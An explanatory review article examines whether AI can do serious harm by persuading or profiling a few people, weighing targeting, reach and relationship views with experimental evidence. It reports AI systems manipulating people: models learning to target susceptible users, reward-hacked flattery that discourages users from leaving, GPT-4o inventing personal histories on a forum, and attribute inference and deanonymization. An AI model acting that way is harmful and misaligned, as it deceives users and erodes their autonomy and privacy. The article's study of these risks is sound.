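# Can AI systems cause serious harm at small scale through targeted prediction and persuasion?

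## What small-scale harm means and how persuasion is measured

AI persuasion is the use of AI systems to change what people believe, want or do. Most of these systems are large language models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from vast amounts of text to write and converse. Small-scale harm is serious damage that comes from influencing few people. A model can hold a long private conversation with one person, and the resulting damage may depend mostly on who that person is. Public worry about AI persuasion draws heavily on the example of social media, where a false or inflammatory message does damage by reaching millions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the risks of general-purpose AI, describes harms from manipulation that range from the exploitation of individuals to the erosion of public trust in information. Small-scale harm is at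 the individual end of that range.

### Two senses of "small scale"

"Small scale" can refer to reach, the number of people a system or message contacts, or to deployment, the number of people who can use the model. If a developer licensed a model to one campaign office, and the office used it to text every voter in a country, the model's deployment would be tiny but its reach would be enormous. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could still cause small-scale harm if, in a private conversation, it talked one of them into emptying a savings account.

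The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for developers of the most advanced models touches on scale as both deployment and reach. On deployment, the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, in the Future of Life Institute's online edition, lists user access among the trigger points at which a developer might run extra evaluations. The Code's definition of harmful manipulation concerns reach. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025) quotes the definition as including "targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers", so targeting a single well-placed official is enough to meet that part of it.

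As a rough test, harm is small-scale if it would still occur had nobody else received the message. For example, a company still loses its money if the only recipient is the finance officer who wires it to a stranger. A false rumour about polling stations causes harm through reach, because the damage depends on many people receiving it.

### Expected harm

A simple account multiplies three quantities:

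$$\text{expected harm} = N \times p \times H$$

Here N is the number of people contacted, p is the probability that contact causes a harmful act that would not otherwise have happened, and H is the harm per act. A person who would have handed over money anyway adds nothing to p, however persuasive the message.

Two invented campaigns show why a small number of targets, N, does not by itself rule out serious harm. A mass mailing contacts 10 million people, persuades one in 100,000 of them to act and costs each victim $500, for an expected harm of $50,000. A targeted campaign contacts 20 people and persuades one in 20, and each victim loses $1 million, for an expected harm of $1 million. The targeted campaign reaches one 500,000th as many people but does twenty times the expected harm, because the probability of persuading each person, p, is 5,000 times higher and the harm per victim, H, is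 2,000 times higher. The example is not evidence of what rates real campaigns achieve.

The targeted campaign's results are also less predictable. The mass mailing yields roughly 100 victims each time. If the 20 people respond independently, the targeted campaign yields no victims in about 36% of attempts (0.95 to the 20th power), and sometimes two or three.

People differ, too, so a more careful version gives each person i a probability and a harm of their own and adds up the products:

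$$\text{expected harm} = \sum_i p_i h_i$$

This matters when the people who are easiest to persuade also have the most to lose. In another invented example, 99 people each have a one in 1,000 chance of acting and $1,000 to lose, and one person has a one in 20 chance and $1 million to lose. Their expected losses add up to about $50,100, nearly all of it from that one person. Multiplying the average probability by the average loss, and then by 100 people, gives only about $1,600.

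The sum helps distinguish several terms that are easy to confuse. Targeting means choosing to influence people for whom the product of p and h is large. Tailoring means fitting a message to what is known about its recipient, to try to raise p for a person already chosen. A given influence moves or harms a susceptible person far more than it does the average person. A high-leverage person, such as a finance officer or the maintainer of a widely used piece of software, has a large h because a single decision of theirs affects many others or a large amount of money.

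A researcher who knows a campaign's total effect may still be unable to tell how much of it is due to N and how much to p. *Blameocracy* (2025), which studies how political rhetoric on Twitter affects the number of donors, estimates a persuasion rate of 0.94%, assuming that everyone on Twitter saw the message. If only a tenth of them did, the same donations imply a rate of about 9.45%. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, point out that exposure to digital content varies far more than its persuasiveness per exposure, so exposure can matter more for mass persuasion. That makes N important when it can range from hundreds to hundreds of millions, but when there are only twenty recipients, only p and H can vary.

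### The predictive loop

Predictive persuasion is influence that relies on a forecast of how a particular person will respond. It works as a loop. Suppose, for example, that a clinic wants a man to come in for a blood-pressure check.

1. The system gathers data on him: his age, the appointments he has missed, what he has written to the clinic before.
2. It forecasts his response to each message it might send.
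3. It chooses the message with the best forecast, or sends nothing.
4. It observes what he does, whether he books, argues or ignores it.
5. It updates its estimate of him, and perhaps of people like him, and starts again.

The forecast in step 2 has to estimate how much each message changes the man's chance of booking. If he has a 70% chance of booking with no reminder and 72% with one, he is easy to predict but hard to influence. A system that predicts only who tends to book will waste effort on people who needed no persuading. The change is hard to estimate because the system never has data on what the same man would do both with and without the reminder.

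Much of targeted persuasion is older than language models. Psychologists usually call it *personalized persuasion*, and *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion* describes it as an "identification-customization" challenge, in which the persuader has to find out a person's preferences, needs and motivations and then fit the content to them. A chatbot can adjust faster than an advertiser because it gets new evidence with every reply, while an advertiser may wait weeks for sales figures. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) give this as one reason to treat generative AI as a new kind of risk, since a system can adapt its strategy to the user's input in real time and, over a long exchange, influence somebody in steps too small to notice. Researchers have also begun trying to predict how people's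 beliefs change in conversations with manipulative models, as in *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026).

The loop can arise unintentionally. Developers often train models on user feedback, and models trained this way can learn to target the users most open to manipulation, according to earlier work reviewed in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026).

### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion, broadly defined, means changing beliefs, attitudes or actions through communication. El-Sayed and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, divide it into rational persuasion and manipulation. An AI output is rationally persuasive if it is likely to shape someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by providing "relevant facts, sound reasons, or other forms of trustworthy evidence". It is manipulative if it is likely to do so by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting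 information, in ways likely to degrade the person's autonomy or the quality of their decision. They classify threats that leave no real choice as coercion, which is separate from both.

Other definitions emphasise secrecy more. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) contrasts reasons that a person can consciously evaluate with influence that often works covertly, and *The Hidden Puppet Master* makes the hidden objective central. Requiring secrecy is probably too narrow, because a guilt trip can work even when the person sees it happening. El-Sayed and colleagues allow for this by including influence that provokes an emotion the person is fully aware of but that runs against their considered judgement. A workable definition is therefore influence that works by deception, pressure or the exploitation of a weakness instead of by reasons the person can inspect.

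El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish process harm from outcome harm. In their scheme, manipulation always involves process harm, an injury to the person's autonomy, even if nothing bad results. Manipulation and honest argument can both lead to outcome harm. For example, sound advice about diet can tip someone into restrictive eating. The product N × p × H counts only outcome harm, so it includes damage done by honest argument and excludes manipulation that has no harmful outcome.

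The line is clear enough on paper, but El-Sayed and colleagues themselves call it "hard to sustain in practice", and two cases show why.

A chatbot might give a saver four true, relevant reasons to buy an investment fund and leave out the exit fee. A reader who checks the conversation line by line would find rational persuasion, but the conversation as a whole misrepresents the fund. El-Sayed and colleagues classify cherry-picking as a change to the "choice environment", a category they rate as having an intermediate risk of harm because any speaker has to select and arrange information. We expect an opponent in a debate to leave things out and we allow for it, but we don't do this for an adviser who appears neutral. The selective argument is manipulation if the missing fact would probably have changed the saver's decision and the saver had no reason to suspect an omission. Judging this takes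 facts outside the transcript, so manipulation is hard to detect automatically. The coding scheme in *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of influence between AI agents, excludes plain factual argument and accurate citation of evidence from its persuasion category, so it could miss a selective case built from accurate citations.

Flattery has a different flaw, which is that it gives the listener no reason to do what the speaker wants and works by making the listener like the speaker. El-Sayed and colleagues put it under trust and rapport, again at intermediate risk, because trust makes people more receptive to both sound arguments and tricks. *Inter-Agent Influence* also separates flattery from manipulation, labelling it "liking". That seems right for a compliment at the start of a good explanation, but wrong when praise replaces evidence, as when a model tells a lonely man that his business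 plan is brilliant and he invests his savings because of it. The same words may matter little to most users and be decisive for one, so a list of forbidden phrases will not separate harmless praise from manipulation.

### How experiments measure persuasion

The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues are a good example of the standard method. Participants answered three questions about how much they agreed with a British policy proposal, and the mean of their answers was their score on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned each participant to a text conversation with an AI persuader, a human persuader or, in the control group, a chatbot that discussed a neutral topic. Afterwards they answered the same questions again. The average effect is the difference between the final scores of the group that talked to a persuader and those of the control group, adjusted for participants'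 initial scores.

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in traits such as age and stubbornness, so a difference between them at the end must come from the conversation or from chance. The control group accounts for changes that would have happened anyway, such as people reconsidering their first answer.

The meaning of a persuasion result depends on what the control group does instead of talking to the persuader. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), the control group read information cards that were also one-sided, so the measured effect is what a conversation adds to one-sided reading material. The British experiments used small talk as the comparison, so their measured effect covers the whole argument. The two figures are not interchangeable, even though both are on a 0 to 100 scale.

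Studies also differ in what they count as success. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) reviewed experiments that measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour, on scales of 5, 7 or 101 points or as a yes or no. To pool the results, they divided each difference in means by the standard deviation, the typical spread of the answers, and corrected for small samples. A 5-point shift in answers with a standard deviation of 25 becomes about 0.2. Some studies only asked people how effective a message seemed, which may overstate its effect.

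Behaviour is the measure closest to the "harmful act" in the definition of p. Akbulut and colleagues added tasks in which participants committed money in line with their final view, and Hackenburg and colleagues let people give away part of a £1 bonus. No ethics review board would let researchers talk a participant out of real savings, so experiments can inform an estimate of p only for harmless acts that cost participants little. H has to be estimated from actual cases. A single session also misses slower kinds of influence, such as building a relationship and reshaping what somebody wants, which Linch (2026) counts as persuasion in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research group Forethought.

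### What an average hides

An average effect of 5 points in an experiment could mean that every participant moved by 5 points, or that one in 20 moved by 100, from flat rejection to full agreement, and the rest did not move. If people do something drastic only after a large change of mind, the first case may produce no harmful acts, while the second could produce one for every 20 people contacted.

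*Randomized experiments to detect and estimate social influence in networks* (2017) notes that an average effect of zero can result from large positive and negative effects in different subgroups canceling out. The individual effect, the change that the message causes in one person, can never be observed directly, because that person either received the message or did not.

The persuasion rate, a measure used by economists, comes closer to p. It is the share of people who act because of a message, among those who would not have acted without it. If 10% of a control group sign a petition, 14.5% of the people who saw a message sign it, and the message put nobody off, then it persuaded 4.5 of every 90 people who would not otherwise have signed, or 5%. Per person contacted, which is how p is measured, the figure is 4.5%. *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (2024)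 argues for similar reasons that average effects are an incomplete measure of persuasion. But Jun and Lee (2018), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, showed that the usual way of calculating the persuasion rate does not in general give the true rate for any population. When they re-examined earlier studies, they also found that persuasive effects vary a great deal between people. Hackenburg and colleagues supplement the average with a different measure, the share of initial opponents who ended up in support, which was 48% after a conversation with AI.

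Rare effects are even harder to measure. If a message moves one person in 1,000 by the full 100 points and nobody else, it raises the mean by a tenth of a point, well within the British experiments' margins of error of about 1.5 points either way. A trial with 1,000 people also has a 37% chance of including no such person. As a rule of thumb, if none of n participants shows an outcome, its true rate could still be as high as 3 in n, with 95% confidence. To rule out a rate of one in 100,000, as in the invented mass mailing, researchers would need about 300,000 participants with no cases.

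Splitting the sample into subgroups helps a little, but each subgroup result is still an average. The more splits a researcher tries, the more likely one is to look important by chance, a danger that *Randomized experiments to detect and estimate social influence in networks* also raises. Who takes part may be a bigger limitation. Hackenburg and colleagues used paid online volunteers, and such a sample is unlikely to include many finance officers with a pending payment or people in the middle of a crisis.

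## The three main positions

Writers on AI persuasion take roughly three positions on whether, and how, influencing a few people can do serious harm. On the targeting view, influencing a few well-chosen people is enough, because an AI system can profile them, out-argue them and persuade them in private. On the reach view, persuasive skill has little effect without an audience, so serious harm still depends on getting the attention of many people. On the relationship view, harm develops slowly as a user becomes attached to a chatbot and dependent on it, even if nobody intends this.

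The three positions differ over the terms in the formula N × p × H. Holders of the targeting view think a persuader can pick people for whom both p and H are large. Holders of the reach view think p is very small outside the laboratory, so only a large N can produce much harm. Holders of the relationship view think p starts low and rises over months of conversation, even though no one picked the person.

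The names are for convenience, and most of the writers below would accept parts of more than one position. Several were writing about larger subjects, such as elections or the long-run future of humanity, so applying their arguments to small-scale harm takes an extra step.

### The targeting view

At its strongest, the argument has four premises:

1. An AI system can learn enough about one person to forecast what will move them.
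2. It can argue as well as the best human persuaders, or better.
3. It can register the person's reactions and adjust to them in a private conversation, where no outsider is present to object.
4. Some people control so much money, access or power that one bad decision of theirs does serious damage.

If all four are true, whoever directs such a system can do serious harm by influencing a handful of people.

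*AI-Powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (Rosenberg, 2026) makes a detailed case for the premises about profiling and adjustment. Louis Rosenberg was an early developer of augmented reality, which blends virtual objects into what a person sees and hears. He expects AI assistants in smart glasses to accompany people all day, and he lists seven ways in which the wearer would be at a disadvantage. The assistant may have the wearer's age, politics and hobbies on file, while the wearer knows nothing about an agent whose face and voice are invented. It may be able to estimate the wearer's mood from voice and expression, but its own expressions reveal nothing. The platform can also record which tactics worked last time, even if the wearer thinks each new character is a stranger. The other four disadvantages are in information, strategy, intelligence and authority.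 Rosenberg includes authority because people tend to defer to an adviser they believe is smarter than they are.

Rosenberg compares the resulting process to a thermostat, which measures a room's temperature and switches the heater on or off to reach the temperature the homeowner set. In his version, a paying sponsor sets an objective, such as getting a person to buy something. The device's sensors pick up the person's reactions, and a generative model keeps changing its approach to bring the person closer to that objective. He calls the risk from this loop the "AI Manipulation Problem" and proposes banning such loops in real time. The loop resembles the one in the blood-pressure example but can repeat many times within a single conversation. Rosenberg describes what a system could do and reports no trial in which one changed an important decision. His scenarios also rely on sensors that an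 ordinary text chatbot lacks.

Text alone may be enough for profiling, though. In an article that Daily Maverick republished in May 2026, Richard Lachman, who wrote a book on AI and human agency, gives the example of a nurse who has mentioned her poor sleep, her burnout and the cost of her divorce on her employer's AI platform. Her hospital is short of staff and now offers extra shifts at a reduced rate, and she asks the chatbot whether to take them. It has enough information to choose the argument most likely to sway her, and she can't tell whose interests it serves. Nobody else sees her conversation, and Lachman points out that the public usually learns of a dishonest campaign because journalists or opponents see it and complain.

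The marketing scholar Jacob Teeny similarly argues in Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* that AI has made it cheap to tailor a pitch to a single customer. A good salesperson who knew everything about a customer could always have done this, but it was rarely worth the expense.

The most famous backer of the premise about skill is Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who predicted in October 2023 that AI would be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) quotes that forecast next to one from October 2026 by Elon Musk, who expects super-persuasive systems to win over many people at once, possibly including himself. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which AI out-argued expert debaters and canvassers, partly support Altman's prediction. Jack Clark, a co-founder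 of the AI company Anthropic, calls those results definitive in his newsletter, but adds that people could match the AI once the researchers placed artificial constraints on it (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 462*).

*Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) gives several reasons why an AI might persuade better than a person. It can draft many replies and send the one with the best predicted effect. It doesn't tire, has no reputation to lose and can keep talking to people whom others find exhausting. It can also contact someone as often as works best, whereas a doctor urging a patient to exercise might have to wait months for the next appointment. The paper also lists disadvantages. An AI has no body language and no first-hand experience, which makes its opinion of a restaurant, for example, worth little. People may also distrust it because of the company or government behind it.

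People's own behaviour may add to the AI's advantage. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. The researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was a human, but a language model wrote the replies in both groups, with instructions to argue against whatever the participant thought. People who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more likely to be persuaded. Many people in the pilot studies thought an AI could not really hold an opinion, or that its position was fixed in advance, so they presumably saw little point in arguing. Most people have little at stake in when they exercise, though, and a finance officer may argue back a good deal more about a large payment.

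The closest thing to a demonstration of predictive persuasion on a few individuals comes from the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players negotiate privately before each move. Burtell and Woodside describe Cicero, a system that Meta built to play the game. Cicero predicted what each player intended to do and used those predictions to write its messages. It came first in an eight-game online tournament against 21 people, who learned only afterwards that it was an AI. But Diplomacy players all follow the same fixed rules and all want to control territory, so their aims are much easier to infer than those of people at work.

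None of these writers says much about the premise that a few people's decisions matter enormously. Burtell and Woodside describe one person who was persuaded, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine. In 2022 Google asked him to check whether its language model LaMDA used discriminatory language. Over many conversations he became convinced that it was sentient, his supervisor put him on leave, and he went public. So an AI can change a technically trained insider's mind about something important without anyone at Google wanting it to. The damage fell mostly on Lemoine's own career, though. In a personal blog post, *The Super Persuasion Powers of AI*, Twyman goes much further and asks whether the models are already winning over some 5,000 key people in Silicon Valley who use them every day. Twyman's evidence consists of remarks one might overhear in a laboratory, such as "Let's just ask the model",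 which could equally be a sign that the model is useful.

In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes made an early attempt to quantify strong AI persuasion. She imagined a person who is warned that an AI may lie and then talks to it for as long as they like. She defined "highly competent persuasion" as a 50% chance that this person would come away trusting the AI above other sources for at least the next few days. She estimated a 15% chance that about $100 million of dedicated work could produce such a system at least a year before AI became capable of long-term strategic planning, but called her numbers "very made-up".

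Barnes worried mainly about whole societies locking in their ideologies, and Burtell and Woodside about personalized persuasion of millions of people at once. Their explanations of why AI might persuade well also apply to a single target, but the argument that persuading one person could cause serious damage also needs the premise about high-leverage people.

### The reach view

Felix Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, accepts that AI can persuade. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), he calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. Getting someone's attention is hard, he argues, and shifting a view they already hold is harder.

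The argument is that an AI can persuade only people who are listening. Being persuasive does little to make strangers listen, since they decide whether to open a message before they know how good it is. Those who do listen seldom give up a firmly held view. Changing enough decisions to cause serious harm therefore requires reaching a very large number of people. A better model does not provide that reach, which depends on money, a platform or an existing following, as it did before AI.

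The probability p from the harm formula can be split to show this:

$$p = p_{\text{engage}} \times p_{\text{act}}$$

The chance p that a recipient does something harmful because of a message is the chance that they engage with it multiplied by the chance that someone who engages then acts. In a paid experiment, nearly everyone engages. Suppose, hypothetically, that outside an experiment only one in 50 recipients engages, and one in five of those acts. Then p is 0.4%, and the persuader has to contact an average of 250 people for each harmful act. A campaign aimed at 20 people would cause 0.08 harmful acts on average, so it would usually cause none.

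Karthik Tadepalli thinks persuasion is harder in real campaigns than in the experiments, which Tadepalli calls "easy-mode persuasion". Participants in the experiments have signed up to pay attention, and their willingness to take part suggests that they don't hold the belief very strongly. The AI can write long, coherent paragraphs, and people treat it as a trustworthy source by default. A canvasser on a doorstep has none of these advantages. Tadepalli looked for the effects of AI persuasion in the 2026 American midterm elections and in foreign influence operations, and found little response from voters and no sign of a swing towards the side that used the most AI.

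Cost estimates support the same conclusion. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading a voter with a language model costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. If writing the arguments were the expensive part of persuasion, the saving should be much larger, because a language model writes them for almost nothing.

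Barnes, too, gave reasons to doubt strong persuasion. Our ancestors lived among people who could gain by manipulating them, so evolution probably favoured those who were hard to manipulate. There should therefore be few easy tricks left to discover. Governments have looked for such tricks without much success, as in MKUltra, the CIA's mind-control research programme. Only about 5% of Americans switched their party leaning between 2011 and 2017, despite the effort campaigns put into changing it.

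Linch, writing for Forethought, is more cautious. He ranks persuasive ability in four tiers: the median human, the median professional at their own job, the best humans, and the superhuman. He guesses that current AI falls somewhere between the first two. He would rank it higher on the experiments alone, but he gives more weight to how rare AI persuasion appears to be in the world, with "some notable exceptions". He notes that the professional fundraisers whom AI beat were asking for fractions of a pound, so the result may tell us little about larger decisions.

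One of his own examples fits the reach view poorly, because it suggests that experiments can understate AI's effects in real use. In OpenAI's internal tests, contractors rated GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile of human writers on a Reddit forum where people post to have their opinions challenged. When researchers in Zurich secretly ran the model on the forum itself, it reached the 98th percentile, partly by inventing personal histories. The result doesn't contradict Simon or Tadepalli on attention, though, because people on that forum were already looking for counterarguments and the model didn't have to compete for their attention.

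These writers do not extend this evidence to small-scale harm. Tadepalli says he is considering only political and social media persuasion. Election results can reveal whether many thousands of people changed their minds, but not whether someone talked one official into a disastrous decision. Someone who holds the targeting view can also accept the invented arithmetic above, because if each harmful act costs $1 million, the expected 0.08 acts from 20 messages still amount to an expected loss of $80,000. Simon mentions scams and cults among the possible harms of persuasive AI, and a scam can ruin one person without reaching anyone else.

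### The relationship view

Some researchers think the main danger comes from the relationships people form with AI, rather than from clever arguments or a clever choice of target. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that people respond socially to anything that talks back, even when they know it is a machine. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary watched him build ELIZA, a simple chatbot, for months, but still asked him to leave the room while she talked to it.

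On this view, a conversation becomes a relationship when each side's behaviour affects the other, the partner would be hard to replace, and past exchanges shape later ones. Whether the user perceives these conditions matters much more than whether the AI feels anything. An assistant's memory and its ability to carry out tasks strengthen all three. Once people feel close to an adviser, they judge its advice less critically and may want to please it, as they would a friend. The relationship then changes their preferences, so their satisfaction is no longer a reliable sign that it is good for them.

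The harm can arise without anyone intending it, because of how developers train the models. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers did not want, as when a cleaning robot knocks over vases so that it has more to clean up. Kirk and colleagues describe a social version, in which a model trained with rewards for long conversations or high ratings may learn to flatter people or discourage them from leaving, at the expense of their long-term well-being. They think this may be most worrying when neither the AI system nor the user intends it, because people can recognize and guard against a direct outside threat, such as a fraudster. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) likewise defines manipulation without requiring intent.

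Some companies aim for engagement, even if they don't intend harm. Burtell and Woodside report that the designers of Xiaoice, a companion chatbot popular in China, built it to maximize the number of turns in a conversation. According to the company's figures, Xiaoice averages 23 turns per session, compared with nine in text conversations between people.

According to the relationship view, people become attached to systems that talk to them. This attachment makes them easier to influence and harder to protect, and ordinary commercial training rewards the behaviour that creates it. A chatbot can therefore seriously harm individual users without choosing them, predicting their behaviour particularly well or promoting any message.

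Experimental evidence supports the part about attachment. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues asked 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A second group of 1,506 people had a single conversation. The researchers altered the model's internal activity to produce five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. At the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to four points. Yet over the month, people with a warm version reported about six points more sadness when the weekly conversations ended, and their sadness rose faster than that of people with a cold version.

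So people came to enjoy the warm AI less while becoming more attached to it, a pattern psychologists associate with dependence. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to their mental or social health. Six points of extra sadness is far from serious harm, but it is an average, so a few people may have taken the ending badly. The comparison is between warm and cold chatbots, so it does not show how either compares with having no chatbot.

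Interviews and case material give more direct evidence of actual harm. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of people with AI companions, counts 19 instances of dependency, the most common relationship-level harm, followed by five of attachment. It also found one divorce. Dependence seems to be the typical problem in that group, and severe social damage seems rare. These counts can't show that the companion caused the trouble, since lonely or unhappy people are also more likely to seek one out.

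*Speaking to No One* (2026) makes the strongest claim on this side, that the risks arise primarily from the interaction itself rather than from error, misuse or individual pathology. It argues that the user experiences what looks like a relationship, although there is no one on the other side. But it also treats "conditions of vulnerability" as part of how the harm develops, so who the user is still matters. The claim is philosophical, and the paper does not measure how often such harm occurs.

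Barnes thought AI was more likely to persuade people through relationships than through exceptional skill alone. In one of her scenarios, a person bonds with an AI companion over some months, and it then influences their opinions about as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would. In another, an assistant is so reliable on everyday matters that people trust it over their friends on questions they can't check. She gave each scenario a 30% chance on the same terms as before, twice her figure for highly competent persuasion. She also pointed out that if a system talks to someone every day, its effect only has to last until the next conversation.

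### Where the positions fit together

Much of the disagreement arises because writers have different harms in mind. Tadepalli could be right that chatbots don't swing elections even if one chatbot deepens a lonely user's dependence and a fraudster uses another to deceive a finance officer. The reach view conflicts with the other two only if it is taken to mean that all serious harm needs a mass audience.

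A relationship also removes what Simon considers the hardest obstacle, which is getting someone's attention. Someone who talks to a companion every evening already gives it their attention, so the chance of engagement in the formula above is again close to 1. This attention is valuable, and *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reports that AI companies have begun to follow social media companies in collecting data on what people do online and selling advertising. If a company did this through private relationships with all its users, the harm could be small-scale in each conversation but large in total.

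Targeting and attachment can also reinforce each other. In the four-week trial, participants rated their comfort in telling the AI personal things at 68 out of 100 on average, and warmer versions raised it further. What people tell the AI is the information someone would need to tailor a message to them. Lachman's argument therefore belongs to both views. The nurse he describes is easy to target because she has confided in the system over time, and he fears that such systems could also gradually reshape a person's view of the world without any single persuasive message.

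The targeting and relationship views still differ on who gets hurt and what would help. If the targeting view is right, most victims should be people someone chose for what they own or control, and Rosenberg's ban on real-time persuasion loops might protect them. If the relationship view is right, most victims will have chosen the chatbot themselves, and a company that complied with a ban on paid persuasion could still harm them through the chatbot's warmth alone.

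### The disputed questions of fact

Seven questions separate the positions:

- How well can an AI system predict an individual, and in particular how a message would change what that person does? The targeting view depends on this far more than the relationship view, since a chatbot can foster dependence in someone it predicts badly.
- Does tailoring make a message more persuasive? Lachman cites studies that found personalized content 65% more persuasive, while Simon reports that tailoring to attitudes and demographics "did not do very much". In the four-week trial, giving the AI a memory of earlier chats made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found it.
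- How far does a conversation with an AI move people, and for how long? A fraudster may need a change of mind to last an hour. A political campaign needs it to last until election day, and a companion can renew it every evening.
- What does manipulation add to honest argument? Simon defines persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect, while Linch includes deception, so the two may be estimating the strength of different things.
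- Are some people far more susceptible than average, and can anyone tell in advance who they are? A fraudster has to find such people first, but a chatbot can harm a susceptible user whom nobody has identified.
- Can an AI influence high-leverage people in practice? They may be no harder to persuade than anyone else, but they often have colleagues, procedures and a second signature between a change of mind and a disaster.
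- How does the total harm compare with what social media does through reach? A large loss to one person and a slight worsening of public debate for millions are difficult to put on one scale, and without some such comparison, "serious" has no fixed meaning.

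## How well AI can predict an individual

The targeting view assumes that an AI system can forecast what will move a particular person. Predicting a person can mean several things, some much easier than others. For Lachman's burnt-out nurse, whose hospital has offered her extra shifts, a system could forecast a trait, such as how anxious or agreeable she is. It could also forecast whether she will take the shifts, or how much a message about her overworked colleagues would change the chance that she does. A persuader needs that last forecast, but researchers have mostly tested forecasts of traits and behaviour, which they can check against what the person reports or does.

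### What a person is like

Computers could judge personality before chatbots worked well. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* describes how, in 2013, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel condensed 55,000 Facebook likes (clicks endorsing a page or post) into 100 broader patterns and used these to predict users' characteristics. *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) compared such predictions with friends' judgements. Its 86,220 volunteers had each filled in a 100-item personality questionnaire. The correlation with the volunteers' own answers was 0.56 for the computer's predictions and 0.49 for the friends' judgements, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

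If the scores follow a bell curve, these numbers mean that the computer would correctly pick the more outgoing of two random volunteers about 69% of the time and a friend would about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Pooled results from many studies are lower. A meta-analysis by Azucar and colleagues found correlations between social media data and personality of 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion, according to *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits*. Income is about as predictable. In *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019) used only the likes and posts of 2,623 Americans to predict their incomes, and the predictions correlated with actual income at up to 0.43.

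Language models have made these forecasts easier to produce without making them much more accurate. A language model can estimate traits from one person's writing, whereas older systems first had to learn from many people who had shared both their Facebook data and their questionnaire answers. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 estimated traits from Facebook status updates with an average correlation of 0.29. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) reports higher correlations, from 0.38 to 0.58 depending on the trait, when the model could ask questions in a guided chat. Participants thought the chat described them as accurately as a standard questionnaire did.

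AI can also judge personality well from short personal texts. *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (2026) tested models on people's streams of thought and daily video diaries. The models' ratings matched people's self-ratings about as closely as other people's ratings usually do, or more closely. But the study did not compare the AI with the participants' actual friends or family, according to the University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind*. Like most of this research, the study also relied on self-ratings, and people may not notice or admit the weaknesses a manipulator would look for.

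Facts about someone's life can be easier to infer than personality. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight attributes, including age, sex, income and location. In one illustration, a commuter complains about waiting to make a "hook turn", and GPT-4 infers that the writer lives in Melbourne, where drivers use this manoeuvre. GPT-4's first guess was right for 85.5% of the attributes. It was most accurate on sex (97.8%) and least accurate on income (62.5%). The work cost about a hundredth as much as it would have with human readers. After a commercial tool removed place names, GPT-4 still located about 55% of the users, down from 86%.

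The 85.5% figure measures how often GPT-4 agreed with the researchers, who inferred the users' attributes from their profiles and never checked them with the users. They tested the models only on the 1,066 attributes they felt at least quite certain about, so GPT-4's accuracy could be much lower on people who reveal little. Staab and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that tries to learn someone's age, sex and location during friendly conversation. It succeeded 59.2% of the time, but GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the users.

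A system may also be able to identify the writer. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that identified users of the technology forum Hacker News from their pseudonymous profiles. When the agent named someone, it was usually right, although it may have left others unnamed. A real name could be more useful than a personality score to someone looking for high-leverage people, because it often leads to an employer and a job title.

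More data does not always produce a better profile, because models also make things up. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) tested 12 models on writing about their users and measured over-inference, the attribution of traits that the user had neither stated nor implied. Over-inference rates ranged from 35% to 49% and were higher for attributes that are harder to observe. In a pilot with longer conversations, most of the models added roughly 5 to 15 inferred attributes per round. Asking a model how much it is guessing may not help, since the models that reported the least over-inference tended to over-infer the most. With only 12 models, though, that pattern could be chance.

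### What a person will do

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tried to simulate 1,052 real Americans. An AI interviewed each of them for two hours about their life and views. The researchers then gave a language model the transcript and told it to answer 177 survey questions as that person would. The questions came from the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey.

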